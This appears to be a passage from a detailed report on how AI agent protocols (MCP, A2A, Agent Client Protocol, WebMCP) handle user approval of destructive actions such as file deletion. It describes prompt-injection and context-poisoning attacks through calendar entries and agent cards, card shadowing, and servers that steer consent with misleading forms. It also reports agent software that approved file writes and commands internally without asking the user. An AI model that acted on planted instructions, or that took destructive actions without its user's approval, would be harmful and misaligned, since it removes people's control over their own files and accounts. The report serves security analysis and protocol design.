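| Consent before any tool call | "must", lower case | Same words | Same words in the June draft |
| Labels describing a tool's behaviour | Not yet in the protocol | Clients MUST distrust them unless the server is trusted | Same rule |
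| Consent to a server's use of the model | "must", lower case, in the overview; SHOULD on the feature's own page | Same in the overview | Gone from the draft overview; SHOULD remains on the feature's own page |

The maintainers kept the clause on human approval word for word for twenty months, including in the July 2026 release. That release broke existing software anyway, so they could have strengthened the clause then. The difficulty of changing an established standard therefore does not explain why they left it the same.

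### Sampling: two reviews for one request

The first revision gave the user a fuller role in a feature called sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model. For example, if the file server cannot determine whether a document called budget-final-old.docx is a draft, it can send the first page to the host with a question for the model. The server's developer then doesn't need an account with an AI company, and the host keeps control of which model answers.

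Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) puts the user into this exchange twice:

1. The server sends a request containing the messages for the model.
2. The host shows the request to the user, who can approve, edit or refuse it.
3. The host sends the approved version to the model, which replies.
4. The host shows the reply to the user, who can again approve or change it.
5. The client returns the approved reply to the server.

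At the first review, the user might notice that a file server is asking about her salary, and at the second, that an answer to a harmless question includes something from elsewhere in her files. The overview accordingly says users should control the prompt and the results the server can see, as well as whether sampling happens at all.

Unlike for tool calls, the specification gives a sample error message for a refused sampling request, "User rejected sampling request", so a server can learn that somebody declined. If a reply arrives, the server cannot tell whether the user read it or the host forwarded it automatically. Both reviews are recommendations (SHOULD), and as with tools, the protocol prescribes no interface for them.

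The reviews would take up a good deal of the user's time. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026), which marks the feature as deprecated but keeps the advice about a human in the loop, includes a diagram of sampling in which the model can also use tools. When the model is asked about the weather in Paris and London, the user gives four approvals, one each for the request, the proposed tool calls, the continuation and the final reply.

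### March 2025: permission to connect

The next revision, dated 26 March 2025, added two features that bear on approval: an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and annotations that describe how a tool behaves (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

Suppose the user's drafts are with an online storage company. Under OAuth, her assistant sends her to the company's page, where she signs in and agrees to let the assistant manage her files. The company issues a token, a string of characters that the client attaches to later requests, and its server refuses requests without a valid token. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the purpose as letting clients make requests to restricted servers "on behalf of resource owners".

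She makes this decision once, probably weeks before the model chooses a file to delete. The token shows that she gave the assistant access to her storage, and it remains valid whether or not she ever sees the name budget-v2.docx. She can also approve an action that her token doesn't authorize. If the token covered only reading, the storage company would refuse a deletion even after she clicked "Allow" in the assistant.

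Authorization is a stronger safeguard than a prompt in one way, because the party that holds the files checks it on every request and does not have to trust the host. It is also much coarser, though it can rule out whole categories of action. Under the July 2026 revision, a server can vary its list of tools according to the token, so if a user granted only read access, the model might never be offered delete_file. That would spare her a prompt for each deletion, but it would not help her here, because she wants the assistant to delete some files and leave others alone.

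The framework did not cover every server either. Authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP. Servers that communicate over HTTP SHOULD follow the framework if they support authorization. Servers that exchange messages with the host directly on the user's computer SHOULD NOT follow it and instead take credentials from their environment. Claude Desktop's first servers were local, and for those the host's prompt remained the main way to stop a deletion. Authorization was still optional in the July 2026 revision, according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor's guide to the subject.

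### Labels that a hostile server can write

Annotations address a practical problem for the host. An assistant that asks before every calendar lookup will annoy its user, so the host needs some way to tell a lookup from a deletion. The annotations of March 2025 let the server's developer attach four yes-or-no labels to a tool, as well as a display title:

| Label | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
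|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

With these labels, a host could run the calendar lookup immediately but ask for approval before running delete_file. MCP's maintainers call this the most common use of annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

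The server's developer writes the labels and may lie. Spahr-Summers raised this problem when he reviewed the proposal, and wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the title. The compromise was to call every label a hint, tell clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation of the official TypeScript kit, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, advises clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

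All four defaults in the table assume the worst, so a careful client already treats an unlabelled tool as one that is destructive and deals with outsiders. A label from an unknown server adds nothing if it confirms these defaults, and if it contradicts them, it could lead the client to skip a prompt, which is what an attacker would want.

The labels are useful when the client trusts the server, but the specification leaves each client to decide which servers to trust. The maintainers report that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client would trust the labels on a file server that a user installed because a forum recommended it. Many servers have no annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts.

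Tools can also be dangerous in combination even when each is labelled accurately. The maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out, which together leave an agent open to data theft. Researchers had already demonstrated an attack with a malicious Google Calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. In the drafts example, a meeting invitation could contain hidden instructions to delete a different folder. The calendar server would correctly label its lookup as read-only, so a host might run it without asking, and the instructions would reach the model. A prompt before the deletion might still save the user's files if it showed the folder's name and she read it.

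Contributors have since proposed more labels, for example to mark tools that handle secrets or return unsafe output. The maintainers counted five proposals in March 2026, one of them written jointly by people at GitHub and OpenAI, while the charter of the Model Context Protocol group that examines annotations gives the number as six. When the maintainers assess new proposals, they distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. If a label is useful only when it is true, they want the guarantee to come from the authorization layer or the system that runs the tool.

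### Reasons for the design, and the objection to it

The designers had good reasons to put the decision in the host, which is the only program that has the whole conversation and the one with a screen in front of the user. Keeping servers simple also made it easier for other companies to write them, which a new protocol needs. According to the project's introduction to the architecture (Model Context Protocol, 2025), MCP covers only the exchange of context and "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs". A chat assistant and a program that sorts server logs overnight can therefore use the same standard, although only the chat assistant has a user to ask for approval.

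Their users also want different things. The maintainers describe developers of autonomous agents who find that confirmations slow them down and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can do little damage. Many of these developers would probably have bypassed a mandatory prompt. The maintainers also describe companies that use MCP internally and want more labels than exist.

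Critics reply that advice is not a safeguard if nobody is bound to follow it, and no binding rule in the MCP specification requires a host to ask its user anything. A draft that one contributor submitted to the IETF in June 2026 goes too far in claiming that the specification has no normative security requirements, because it has included several MUSTs for servers since the first revision. In *MCP security isn’t inevitable*, Stanley worries about what will develop where binding rules are missing. Thousands of servers copy the same patterns, so a careless habit spreads to many organisations at once, and he asks whether the ecosystem will build places where somebody can enforce limits or come to accept convenient defaults as normal.

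MCP "cannot enforce" its principles on live traffic, but anyone can install a host and test it. A tester could connect the host to a dummy server with a tool called delete_file, assign a task that requires a deletion, and check whether a prompt showing the file's path appears before the server receives the call. For this test to work, the specification would need to state which calls require a prompt, what the prompt must show, and whether approval in advance counts. The annotations of March 2025 supplied most of the terms needed for such a rule. The specification could have required clients to ask before calling any tool that a trusted server has not marked as read-only, unless the user has already approved that tool. Under the existing text, a host that never asks can still comply if its maker had reasons and weighed them.

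Stricter wording in the protocol would not have been enough by itself. The cookie rule of 1997 was specific and easy to test, but browser makers left it out of their defaults. Anthropic was better placed than the IETF had been, because in November 2024 it controlled both the protocol's text and a popular host. It could briefly have written a testable rule and shown in its own product that people would tolerate it. Each new host made by another company reduced that advantage.

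In these months, a storage company had few ways to make sure that a customer had approved a deletion. Sampling requests went to the model, and the user was at most a reviewer. The company could split deletion into two tools, one that returned a confirmation code and another that deleted the file when given the code, but the model could call both in a row without involving anyone. MCP had no way for a server to send the user a question until it added elicitation in June 2025.

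## March to August 2025: rivals adopt MCP, and Agent2Agent appears

Anthropic was soon no longer the main company deciding how MCP hosts treat their users. OpenAI and Microsoft announced support for the protocol in March 2025, and Google followed in April. By December, Model Context Protocol listed ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot as clients alongside Claude and the programming tools Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The specification recommends but does not require prompting the user before a tool call, so each company could decide when to do so.

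### Why competitors adopted Anthropic's protocol

MCP gave Anthropic little control over the companies that used it. Its messages are the same whichever model picks the tool, so OpenAI could connect ChatGPT to a Slack server without sending Anthropic data or money. ChatGPT also gained access to services for which other people had already written servers. If OpenAI had published a rival format, it would have had to persuade each service to write and maintain a second server, and developers short of time would probably have supported only the more popular format.

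Anthropic controlled the project until December 2025, so the remaining risk was that it would change the specification to suit Claude. The specification was open, which limited that risk because the other companies could have continued with their own copy. They could also still compete on the quality and price of their models, which matter more to their income than the format of a tool call.

A host reaches the same services whether or not it asks the user first, so the reasons MCP spread so fast did not lead hosts to adopt any particular kind of approval prompt.

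In December 2025 the project reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of its development kits and 10,000 active servers. That is about 9,700 downloads a month per active server, so most downloads cannot come from people starting a new public server, and automated systems probably account for many of them. The announcement does not define "active", and the count may leave out companies' private servers. Neither figure measures how many tool calls agents made, how many of those calls changed or deleted something, or how many a person approved. The list of clients is better evidence that MCP had won the contest over tools, because it includes direct competitors that had the money to build an alternative.

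### Agent cards and discovery

Google published A2A in April 2025 with the support of more than 50 organisations. Suppose the user's assistant hands the whole clean-up to an agent that the storage company runs, instead of calling delete_file itself. The assistant first has to find out what that agent can do and how to reach it.

It gets this from an agent card, a file that the storage company publishes at a fixed address on its website, ending in "/.well-known/agent-card.json". A shortened card might look like this:

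```json
{"name": "Storage Agent",
 "description": "Finds, sorts and deletes a customer's files",
 "supportedInterfaces": [{"url": "https://storage.example/a2a",
                          "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
                          "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": true},
 "skills": [{"id": "clear-files",
             "name": "Clear old files",
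             "description": "Deletes files that match a request",
             "tags": ["files", "deletion"]}]}
```

The list of interfaces gives the addresses in order of preference, and the client uses the first one whose format it supports. The card can also state how a client must log in and which permissions a particular skill requires, so the storage company could require more permissions for "clear-files" than for a search.

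Unlike an MCP tool, a skill has no schema for its arguments and no labels such as read-only or destructive. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a data format reference, calls skills largely descriptive and explains them as things the agent is likely to succeed at. A host that wanted to warn its user before handing over a destructive task would have to infer the danger from the skill's description or tags.

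A fixed address helps only if the assistant already knows which company to look up. According to Ghumare, A2A has no standard registry of agents, and matching a task to a skill still takes a model's judgment or a table that the developer writes. The user may therefore have no part in choosing the agent that gets access to her files. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because agents can read one another's cards and delegate tasks "without a human brokering the handoff". In context, the phrase refers to saving engineers from building a custom integration for every pair of agents. It describes how a task begins, and a person can still intervene later if the task stops.

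### One task, state by state

The assistant sends the storage agent a message in ordinary language: "Delete my budget drafts from before 3 June." The storage agent can reply at once with a message, which suits a quick question, or open a task, which has an identifier and a current state. Version 1.0 of A2A has nine task states, including UNSPECIFIED, a technical placeholder. Their full names begin with "TASK_STATE_".

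| State | Kind | What it would mean for the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| SUBMITTED | Active | The storage agent has accepted the message and opened a task |
| WORKING | Active | It is searching for the drafts or deleting them |
| INPUT_REQUIRED | Interrupted | It needs to know whether budget-final-old.docx is a draft |
| AUTH_REQUIRED | Interrupted | It needs authority to delete the files |
| COMPLETED | Final | It has deleted them and returned a list |
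| FAILED | Final | It ran into an error |
| CANCELED | Final | The assistant stopped the task in time |
| REJECTED | Final | The storage agent declined the work |

In the example, the task passes from SUBMITTED to WORKING while the agent searches, and then to INPUT_REQUIRED because of the ambiguous file. The assistant replies with the same task identifier, confirming that the file is a draft, and the task returns to WORKING. The agent now has three files to delete, but the company's policy is to get permission for permanent deletions, so the agent stops again:

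```json
{"id": "task-41",
 "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
            "message": {"messageId": "m-3",
                        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
                        "parts": [{"text":
                          "Permanently deleting 3 files requires approval."}]}}}
```

Once the agent has permission, the task goes back to WORKING and ends as COMPLETED. The result, which A2A calls an artifact, is a list of the deleted files.

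By default, the assistant's original request stays open until the task ends or reaches one of the two interrupted states, so the assistant receives a question from the storage agent without having to check for it. For long jobs, the assistant can ask for an immediate reply instead, then check the task periodically, keep a stream of updates open, or register a web address for notifications.

The assistant can also request cancellation, but A2A does not guarantee success, since the task may have already finished or reached a point where the agent cannot stop. A2A has no operation for undoing a task. If the user presses Stop after two of the three deletions, cancellation may save the third file, but the other two stay deleted unless the storage company keeps a backup.

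### Who answers when a task stops

Google Cloud's reference page *REST Resource* defines INPUT_REQUIRED as the state in which the agent "requires additional user input to proceed". In A2A, though, "user" means the client, and every message from the client to the server has the role "ROLE_USER". Under the specification, the client may be an application or an agent acting for a user "or another system". If the assistant decides on its own that budget-final-old.docx is a draft, its answer is labeled "ROLE_USER", just like one the user typed.

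The client's developer makes the choice. AG2, a framework for building agents, gives developers a function that runs when a remote task reaches INPUT_REQUIRED. In AG2's *Advanced*, the example function prints the question and waits for a person to type a reply. A developer could have a model reply instead, and the storage agent would not be able to tell. AG2 also leaves the question out of the final response, so a user who reads only that response might never learn that a question was asked.

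This is reasonable for many questions. The conversation may already show which files are drafts, so the assistant can answer without asking the user again. But because the assistant can answer without the user, INPUT_REQUIRED is a poor way to get consent to a deletion.

AUTH_REQUIRED looks more promising, but its meaning has shifted. AGNTCY and Ghumare treat the state as new in version 1.0, although Google's earlier A2A specification already had a section on in-task authentication, for an agent that needs further credentials to reach another system on the user's behalf. Google Cloud's one-line definition still refers to authentication, which establishes identity. AGNTCY describes a wider use that includes authorisation, or permission to act, so an agent may stop because it lacks a token or because the next step is destructive and needs a human decision.

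Software can solve the first problem on its own, for instance by fetching a stored token, but only a person can solve the second. Both produce the same state, and the status has no field to distinguish them, only a free-text message. A client that handles AUTH_REQUIRED by looking for a suitable token could therefore supply the credential for a deletion before the user has seen the request.

The storage company can prevent this by controlling how the permission comes back. Ghumare advises sending credentials outside the chain of agents, over a channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent through it. If the company sends the user to its own page, makes her sign in again and lists the three files there, it gets evidence directly from her instead of relying on the assistant's report. This is a better safeguard than an MCP host's prompt,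 which the server cannot observe. A2A permits it but does not require it, and the company still learns only that somebody with her login approved.

The specification's working draft adds that agents MUST NOT treat the move into AUTH_REQUIRED alone as authorisation. They also must not assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for that. If the user approves three deletions and then asks the agent to tidy another folder, the approval does not automatically cover the new request. MCP has no comparable rule for the user's prompt. But A2A's rule applies only after an agent has stopped to ask, and A2A does not list any actions that require it to stop.

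### The part of the approval chain that nobody has built

AGNTCY describes a longer chain, in which an engineer tells an orchestrating agent to find out why a checkout page has slowed down and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the job to a specialist agent, which reads logs and finds that restarting a payments service would help. A server rule requires approval for the restart, so the specialist's task moves to AUTH_REQUIRED. The orchestrator's task does the same, and the engineer sees the approval request.

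She then has both the aim she set and the specific action proposed. AGNTCY considers neither enough to judge by alone. A restart may look reasonable on its own but make no sense as a fix for a slow page, and she can't tell from the aim "fix it if that's safe" which service is about to go down. MCP hosts can show her both for a single tool call, but A2A can preserve them across several handovers.

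AGNTCY counts five of the nine steps in this example as working with existing software: delegation, verification of the specialist's identity, the routine work, the final check at the server, and closing the task. The steps that carry an approval back and forth are incomplete. As of August 2026, nobody had defined a standard object that ties a person's approval to one task, one action and one resource for a limited time, or linked AGNTCY's own approval rules to A2A's AUTH_REQUIRED state.

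AGNTCY's software can already ask a person for approval on their registered device, showing which agent is calling which tool. It does this at an MCP server, because an MCP call names its tool. An A2A message does not name the requested skill, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text, and a rule such as "ask before clear-files" has nothing definite to match when the message arrives. AGNTCY proposes an extension that would let the sender declare the skill, actions and resources in advance. The declaration could only narrow the sender's existing permissions, since otherwise an attacker could declare a permission it did not have.

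Under this proposal, the storage agent could refuse to delete photographs if the assistant had declared only documents. The proposal would not prove that the user had agreed to the declaration. Proving that would still require the missing approval object, and a company willing to accept one from another company.

### Signed cards

Before the first message, the card is the assistant's only source of information about the storage agent, so a false card can do a lot of damage. Ghumare cites two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks described. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker. In context poisoning, the card's descriptions contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them.

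Version 0.3, in July 2025, added a field for signatures. Version 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, fixed how to produce and check them:

1. The storage company puts the card into a canonical form, with a set order of fields and set spacing, so that the same card always yields the same text.
2. It signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature, which identifies the matching public key.
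3. The assistant downloads the card and puts it into the same canonical form.
4. It gets the public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address after signing, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed this exact card, but an attacker can sign a card with their own key. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) and Microsoft therefore go too far in describing signed cards as "cryptographic identity verification". The assistant still has to check that the key belongs to the storage company and decide whether to trust that company with the user's files. AGNTCY tries to fill part of this gap with a credential called an Agent Badge, which can draw on a company's existing login system, but the party that reads the badge still has to make the decision about trust. Signing does nothing against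 context poisoning if the company that signed the card also wrote the malicious description.

Signatures are also optional in A2A. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, developers who use that framework have to turn on signing and checking separately. A storage company may therefore sign its card even if the assistant reading it doesn't check the signature.

### Rivals pool their work

On 23 June 2025 Google transferred the A2A specification, development kits and accompanying tools to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. Linux Foundation (2025) announced the project with the support of more than 100 companies. Its founders were Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, several of which compete in cloud services or business software. A2A was less than three months old at the time, whereas Anthropic kept MCP for over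 a year before handing it over.

Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025), in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, named agent identity, delegated authority and governance policy among the subjects of future standards that would complement A2A. They left the question of what a person has authorised outside the protocol at the time when adding it would have disrupted the fewest users. They had another chance to add it nine months later, in version 1.0. According to Ghumare, that version's changes to field names and message formats broke every program that read version 0.3, but it still left others to define what an authorisation means.

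One argument for that restraint is that banks, hospitals and software companies already have their own permission systems, and a protocol that imposed one model would have put many of them off. But the designers could have specified a common format for stating which action a person approved and when that approval expires, while letting each company decide whom to ask and what to accept. A2A's signature rules take a similar approach, specifying how to verify a card but letting whoever reads it decide whether to trust it.

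In August 2025, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A, a direct competitor. The Agentic AI Foundation sees the merger as a sign that the field was moving toward one shared standard. By April 2026, IBM Research had a seat on A2A's technical steering committee alongside the seven founders. Kang and Diponegoro found that neither protocol defined when a decision must go to a person, so the merger made little difference to human oversight.

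Cisco instead created AGNTCY to give agents common ways to find and contact each other. Luca Muscariello, a Cisco engineer, recalls starting work on agents at the end of 2024, convinced that systems of many agents would need this. Cisco later gave AGNTCY to the Linux Foundation as well. When the foundation launched the A2A project in June 2025, Cisco joined as a founding member and said it was building A2A into AGNTCY's components, which include a directory of agents, an identity service and encrypted messaging. These components supply some of what A2A leaves out, so AGNTCY's designers benefit if A2A's core continues to omit those functions.

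Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) lists the steering committee's eight members, all of them technology companies that sell to businesses. The move to a foundation stopped any one company from controlling the protocol's text, but it gave no seat to the people whose files, messages or money agents handle. In August 2026 the project moved again, to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation.

### Companies, phones and "dual authorization"

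The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 organisations supporting A2A in April 2026, including the cloud providers that sell A2A services. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number at over 100 in the same month. Supporting organisations do not necessarily run A2A in any product. In the audit by Kochar and colleagues, only five of 22 large companies did. The Linux Foundation reports production use in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but gives no figures for tasks or users. Software releases also lagged behind the specification. The Microsoft packages that implement version 1.0 were still in preview in late April 2026, and the JavaScript kit did not reach general release until 22 July.

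Microsoft's example of how A2A can fit into a company's existing controls involves a purchasing agent and a compliance reviewer, which is also an agent and is run by a partner team. Company policy requires a compliance review for every purchase request above a certain value. In the sample code, however, the purchasing agent's instructions say only: "Hand off to compliance when review is needed." The model therefore decides whether a purchase needs review, and nothing in the exchange shows whether a person ever looks at it. The compliance team could use AUTH_REQUIRED to bring somebody in, but the sample does not. A firm that replaced a manager's signature with this arrangement would still have a review step but could lose the human judgment that the step was meant to provide.

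A2A's largest consumer deployment is on phones. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant built into HarmonyOS, and the agents inside individual apps. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Celia can hand an app's agent a long-running task, operate the app's screens through an agent, or request recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect this way to the assistants of Huawei and of Android phone makers, which lets users start a message, voice call or video call through the assistant.

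A message sent to the wrong person can be as hard to undo as a deletion, so it matters what the user has to approve. The foundation's announcement describes the WeChat connection as running with "dual authorization through the A2A protocol" but does not explain the term. It could mean that the user grants permission once in the phone's assistant and once in WeChat, after which the assistant can send messages freely. It could also mean that she confirms each message, or that the two companies' systems authorise each other without involving her. A2A's specification does not settle which meaning applies, because it leaves the scope of an authorisation to the companies that implement it.

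## June to November 2025: asking the user becomes a protocol message

The MCP revision of 18 June 2025 introduced elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information or confirmation while it works on a tool call. The server sends the request to the client, and the host shows it to the user and returns the reply. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025), the page that introduced the feature, warned that the design might change. In November the maintainers added a second mode that takes the user to a web page outside the application.

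Two other projects worked on their own approval messages around the same time. Zed, which makes a code editor, started the Agent Client Protocol to connect editors with coding agents. People at Microsoft and Google were drafting WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser.

### "Delete 3 files?"

Suppose the storage company adds a tool called delete_files that accepts a pattern instead of a single path. The model calls it with drafts/budget-*.docx. The server finds three matches, keeps the call open and sends the client this request:

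```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "elicitation/create",
 "params": {
   "message": "Delete 3 files? budget-v1.docx, budget-v2.docx, budget-final-old.docx",
   "requestedSchema": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {"confirm": {"type": "boolean",
                                "title": "Delete permanently"}},
     "required": ["confirm"]}}}
```

The server's developer writes the message. The schema describes a flat form, which can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no boxes and choices from a list but no nested structures, so that any host can draw it without much work. The user can reply in three ways:

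| Reply | What the user did | What the storage server should do |
|---|---|---|
| accept | Submitted the form | Read her answer and act on it |
| decline | Clicked "No" or "Reject" | Keep the files, and perhaps offer an alternative |
| cancel | Closed the window without choosing | Keep the files, and perhaps ask again later |

"Accept" means only that she submitted the form. If she submits it with the box empty, the reply is "accept" with "confirm" set to false, and a server that checks only the first field would delete her drafts. The form's wording can also steer her, and so can its default values. Since November 2025, clients that support defaults SHOULD pre-fill them, so a server could nudge her to agree by presenting a deletion form with the box already ticked, as some consent banners do.

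GitHub uses the same feature more carefully. According to 凤凰网's *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report, GitHub's server can require the user to type a repository's name before an agent deletes it. Typing a name takes more attention than clicking a button, but it is weak proof that a person was there, since the host usually has the name and could fill it in.

In June, the rules for the host were all recommendations. The host SHOULD make clear which server is asking, let the user change her answers before sending them, and give her a way to refuse. It SHOULD also limit how often servers can ask, because otherwise a server could repeat a question until she gave in.

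### A link out of the application

The June text prohibited servers from using elicitation to request "sensitive information" but did not define the term, and its own sample form asked for an email address and an age. A server that needed a password or a payment had no standard way to get one. Anything the user types into a form passes through the host, and Barbettini and Dawson (2025) warned in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that developers would fall back on insecure practices such as using forms to request API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to an account.

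Their proposal, dated 22 July 2025, was to send a link instead. They decided against having the host handle sign-ins and payments itself because it would have collected credentials for other companies' services and passed them to the server, which MCP's security guidance forbids. Hosts would also have had to meet the payment card industry's security rules. Barbettini (2026) summed up the reasoning in the conference talk *URL Elicitation deep dive*: "Some interactions are too sensitive to be chat messages." The maintainers accepted the proposal and included it in the 25 November revision.

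Most of the proposal is about secrets and money, but the November edition of Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) also allows URL mode for "other sensitive or secure operations", and a permanent deletion could be one of them. With the drafts, it would work like this:

1. The model calls delete_files, and the server replies with a link to a page on storage.example and a sentence explaining why the user should open it.
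2. The host shows her the address and asks whether to open it.
3. She agrees. The host opens her browser and returns "accept" to the server.
4. The storage company's page checks that she is signed in, lists the three files and asks her to confirm.
5. She confirms, and the server deletes the files. It MAY notify the client that the interaction is complete.

The customer answers the company directly, as she does on a sign-in page under A2A. In this mode, the "accept" in the third step means only that she agreed to open the link, so a server that deleted the files then would do so before she had seen the list. The server can also reject the original tool call with an error that contains the link, and the client can repeat the call once she has finished.

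Links are risky because someone other than the person who started the request may open them. In Model Context Protocol's example, Alice and Bob use the same server. Alice starts a request to connect an outside account, then tricks Bob into opening the link. Bob signs in, thinking he is connecting his own account, and the server attaches his credentials to Alice's session. Servers therefore MUST check that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request. Hosts MUST show the full address and MUST open the page so that neither the host nor the model can read what the user types there.

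The November revision also clarified that "sensitive" means secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, so the ban does not cover names and email addresses. The schema cannot exclude a text field labelled "password", so a hostile server can still put one in a form, and the user has to notice it and refuse.

### Questions a server chooses and questions a host owes

In November the maintainers raised the host's main elicitation duties from SHOULD to MUST. A host that supports elicitation now has to identify the server that is asking, provide clear ways to decline, and get the user's consent before opening a link. But it still only SHOULD ask before a tool call that deletes the user's files, so the consent rule is stricter for opening a link than for deleting files.

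One likely reason is that elicitation is optional. Developers of unattended programs can leave it out of the capabilities their programs declare, and then none of these duties apply. A compulsory prompt before tool calls would have applied to those programs too. But the designers could have let hosts declare that a user is present, and required those hosts to ask the user before calling a tool.

The new duties also begin only after a server has sent a question, and no rule requires a server to send one. The storage company therefore decides whether to ask the user about her drafts.

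The company is well placed to ask. The host receives only a pattern, drafts/budget-*.docx, while the server can check how many files match and whether a backup exists. The server's question also reaches the user when the host runs every call without asking, even if hidden instructions in a calendar invitation prompted the call. And the company has a reason to ask, because its customers will complain to it about lost files.

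A hostile server deletes files without asking, so the host's prompt is the only one the user sees. Even among honest companies, an online shop has less reason to add a confirmation than a file store does, because it loses sales when it interrupts a purchase. Using both prompts covers more cases, but the user may approve "Allow delete_files?" in the host and see "Delete 3 files?" from the server a second later, when she is least inclined to read it.

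### Permission requests in a code editor

An MCP host both runs the model and shows prompts to the user. The Agent Client Protocol splits these jobs between two programs, often from different companies. A coding agent such as Claude Code runs the model, while the user works in an editor, so the agent has to send the editor a message to reach the user.

Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls* describes how an agent asks the user for permission. The agent first reports the action it plans, with a title and a kind such as "read", "edit" or "delete", and can attach the old and new text of a file so that the editor can show the change. It then sends a "session/request_permission" message with a list of options, each classed as allow once, allow always, reject once or reject always. The editor returns the option the user picked.

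This describes an approval better than MCP ever has for its tool prompt. The request names a specific tool call, and the answer distinguishes permission for one action from standing permission. Standing permission is vague, though, because "allow always" means to allow "this operation" and remember the choice, and the operation isn't defined. If the user picks it for deleting budget-v1.docx, the agent's developer decides whether it covers that file, that folder or every later deletion.

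The agent MAY ask for permission, and the editor MAY answer automatically according to the user's settings. Some software has used that freedom to leave the user out. A developer with the user name jflam reported that GitHub's Copilot command-line agent, when run under this protocol, approved file writes and shell commands internally and sent editors no permission requests for them. Rivet's *Approvals*, the documentation of a product that runs agents, states that the default policy allows every request automatically and neither sends nor stores a record of it. A developer has to set the policy to "ask" before anyone sees a question. On Cursor's user forum, a request titled *ACP*, after the protocol's initials, complained that Cursor left out "reject always", one of the four kinds of answer, so users had to refuse the same unwanted tool repeatedly.

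The *Proposal*, posted by one contributor on the project's GitHub discussion board, tried to close the gap by making permission a MUST before an agent writes a file or runs a command through the editor. The contributor had examined the protocol's Python library and found that an agent could write to any path, including the file that controls who can log in to the computer remotely, with no check. Coding agents also read web pages and other outside text through MCP, so an instruction hidden there could end up as a command on the user's machine. One reply held that permission was each agent's responsibility and that people with automated workflows "would be frustrated" by constant requests. Another participant suggested a compromise in which every risky operation would carry a declared decision, even an automatic one. A log could then distinguish an action that a policy had allowed from one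 that nobody had considered.

The compromise would not have interrupted automated users, since it required only a record, but the protocol's second version did not adopt it. In that version of Agent Client Protocol's *Tool Calls*, the agent still MAY ask and the editor still MAY answer by itself. The new version does improve the request by adding its own title, an optional explanation and a structured field that can contain the exact command and the folder it would run in. An agent that receives an outcome it does not recognise MUST NOT treat it as approval. However, a request needs only one option, and the sample request for running a test suite offers only "Allow once", so a user who objects would have to cancel the work under way.

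Under the Agent Client Protocol, editors that cannot interpret the structured field should show a generic prompt or decline. With a generic prompt, the user could be approving a deletion that her editor cannot describe.

### Confirmation inside a web page

WebMCP applies the idea to websites. The storage company's page could offer delete_files to an agent in the user's browser, so the agent could call it directly instead of finding the right buttons on the screen. According to InfoQ (2026), WebMCP works entirely on the client side and leaves out MCP's server-side concepts. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* states that it is a draft and is neither a W3C standard nor on the W3C standards track.

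Brosset (2026) lists the method requestUserInteraction among the additions since August 2025 and says its purpose is to keep the human in the loop. MCPcat's *Build a WebMCP confirmation flow with requestUserInteraction* shows it in a tool that deletes an account. The page's code calls the method, and the agent waits while a dialog asks the user whether to delete the account permanently. If the user refuses, the tool stops with an error.

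The website writes and displays the question, so the storage company decides what she sees. This works when she is looking at the page, but not when the agent operates a browser on a remote computer, where she would never see the dialog. On 9 June 2026 bwalderman (2026), a collaborator on the draft, proposed replacing the method with requestUserInput, which keeps the in-page dialog and adds form and URL modes, modelled on MCP's, that also work when the browser is remote. The group took up the proposal two days later, under an agenda item about human oversight for clients other than browsers (W3C, 2026).

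A separate group, the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, urged people to comment on WebMCP before "implementation momentum makes the current design effectively permanent". The draft could still change in 2026. In August, Tiwari (2026) noted in *WebMCP in 2026* that the interface had moved within the browser, Chrome was running a public trial, Edge kept the feature behind a setting, and Firefox and Safari had made no commitment.

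### Who asks, who displays, who can check

The opening section's four questions separate these hooks from each other and from the host's own prompt in MCP:

| Hook | Message or advice? | How binding? | Who shows it? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP host's prompt before a tool call | Advice | Host SHOULD ask | Host | Nobody outside the host |
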